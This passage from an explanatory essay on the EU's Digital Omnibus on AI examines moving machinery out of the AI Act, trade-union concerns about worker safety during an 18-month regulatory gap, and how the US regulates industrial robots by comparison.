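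The omnibus itself contains the best reply to this objection. In one recital, the European Parliament and Council write that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", because it addresses risks such as unpredictable models and poor robustness. A few pages later, they move machinery out because the two laws "might lead to overlaps". The Machinery Regulation has no rules on the quality of training data, for example, so the AI Act would have duplicated nothing there. The objection is stronger about administration than about content, although the Act already let companies combine much of the paperwork.

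*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports that the machinery amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for the omnibus as a whole, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that AI safeguards for machinery will be unsettled until August 2028, and that responsibility must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and the driver and safety representative have no record from which to find out why.

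The Machinery Regulation's own rules start in January 2027, so "limbo" is a little too strong. Those rules would require a record in the forklift case if the detector counts as self-evolving. Ståhl and Romani are right about access, since the record is for the authorities, and right that standards can't replace legal duties. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, but these only show how to meet requirements, and the corresponding requirements for machinery do not exist until the Commission adds them.

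That leaves a gap of just over 18 months. Whether workers end up with less protection depends mostly on what the Commission writes. The law calls for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Parliament or the Council can block a text that falls short, but a veto close to the deadline would lengthen the gap.

### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of either law. OSHA regulates employers, not robot makers, and has no standard for robots. Its inspectors rely on general rules, such as those on lockout and machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep a workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Robot makers follow the national version of ISO 10218 largely because customers expect it, and no federal law requires an outside body to assess a machine-learning system that detects people before it is sold. This lets American companies try new designs sooner,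 and an employer can't use a missing certificate as an excuse for an unsafe robot cell. But the authorities often examine a cell closely only after someone has been hurt, as they did at Ajin.
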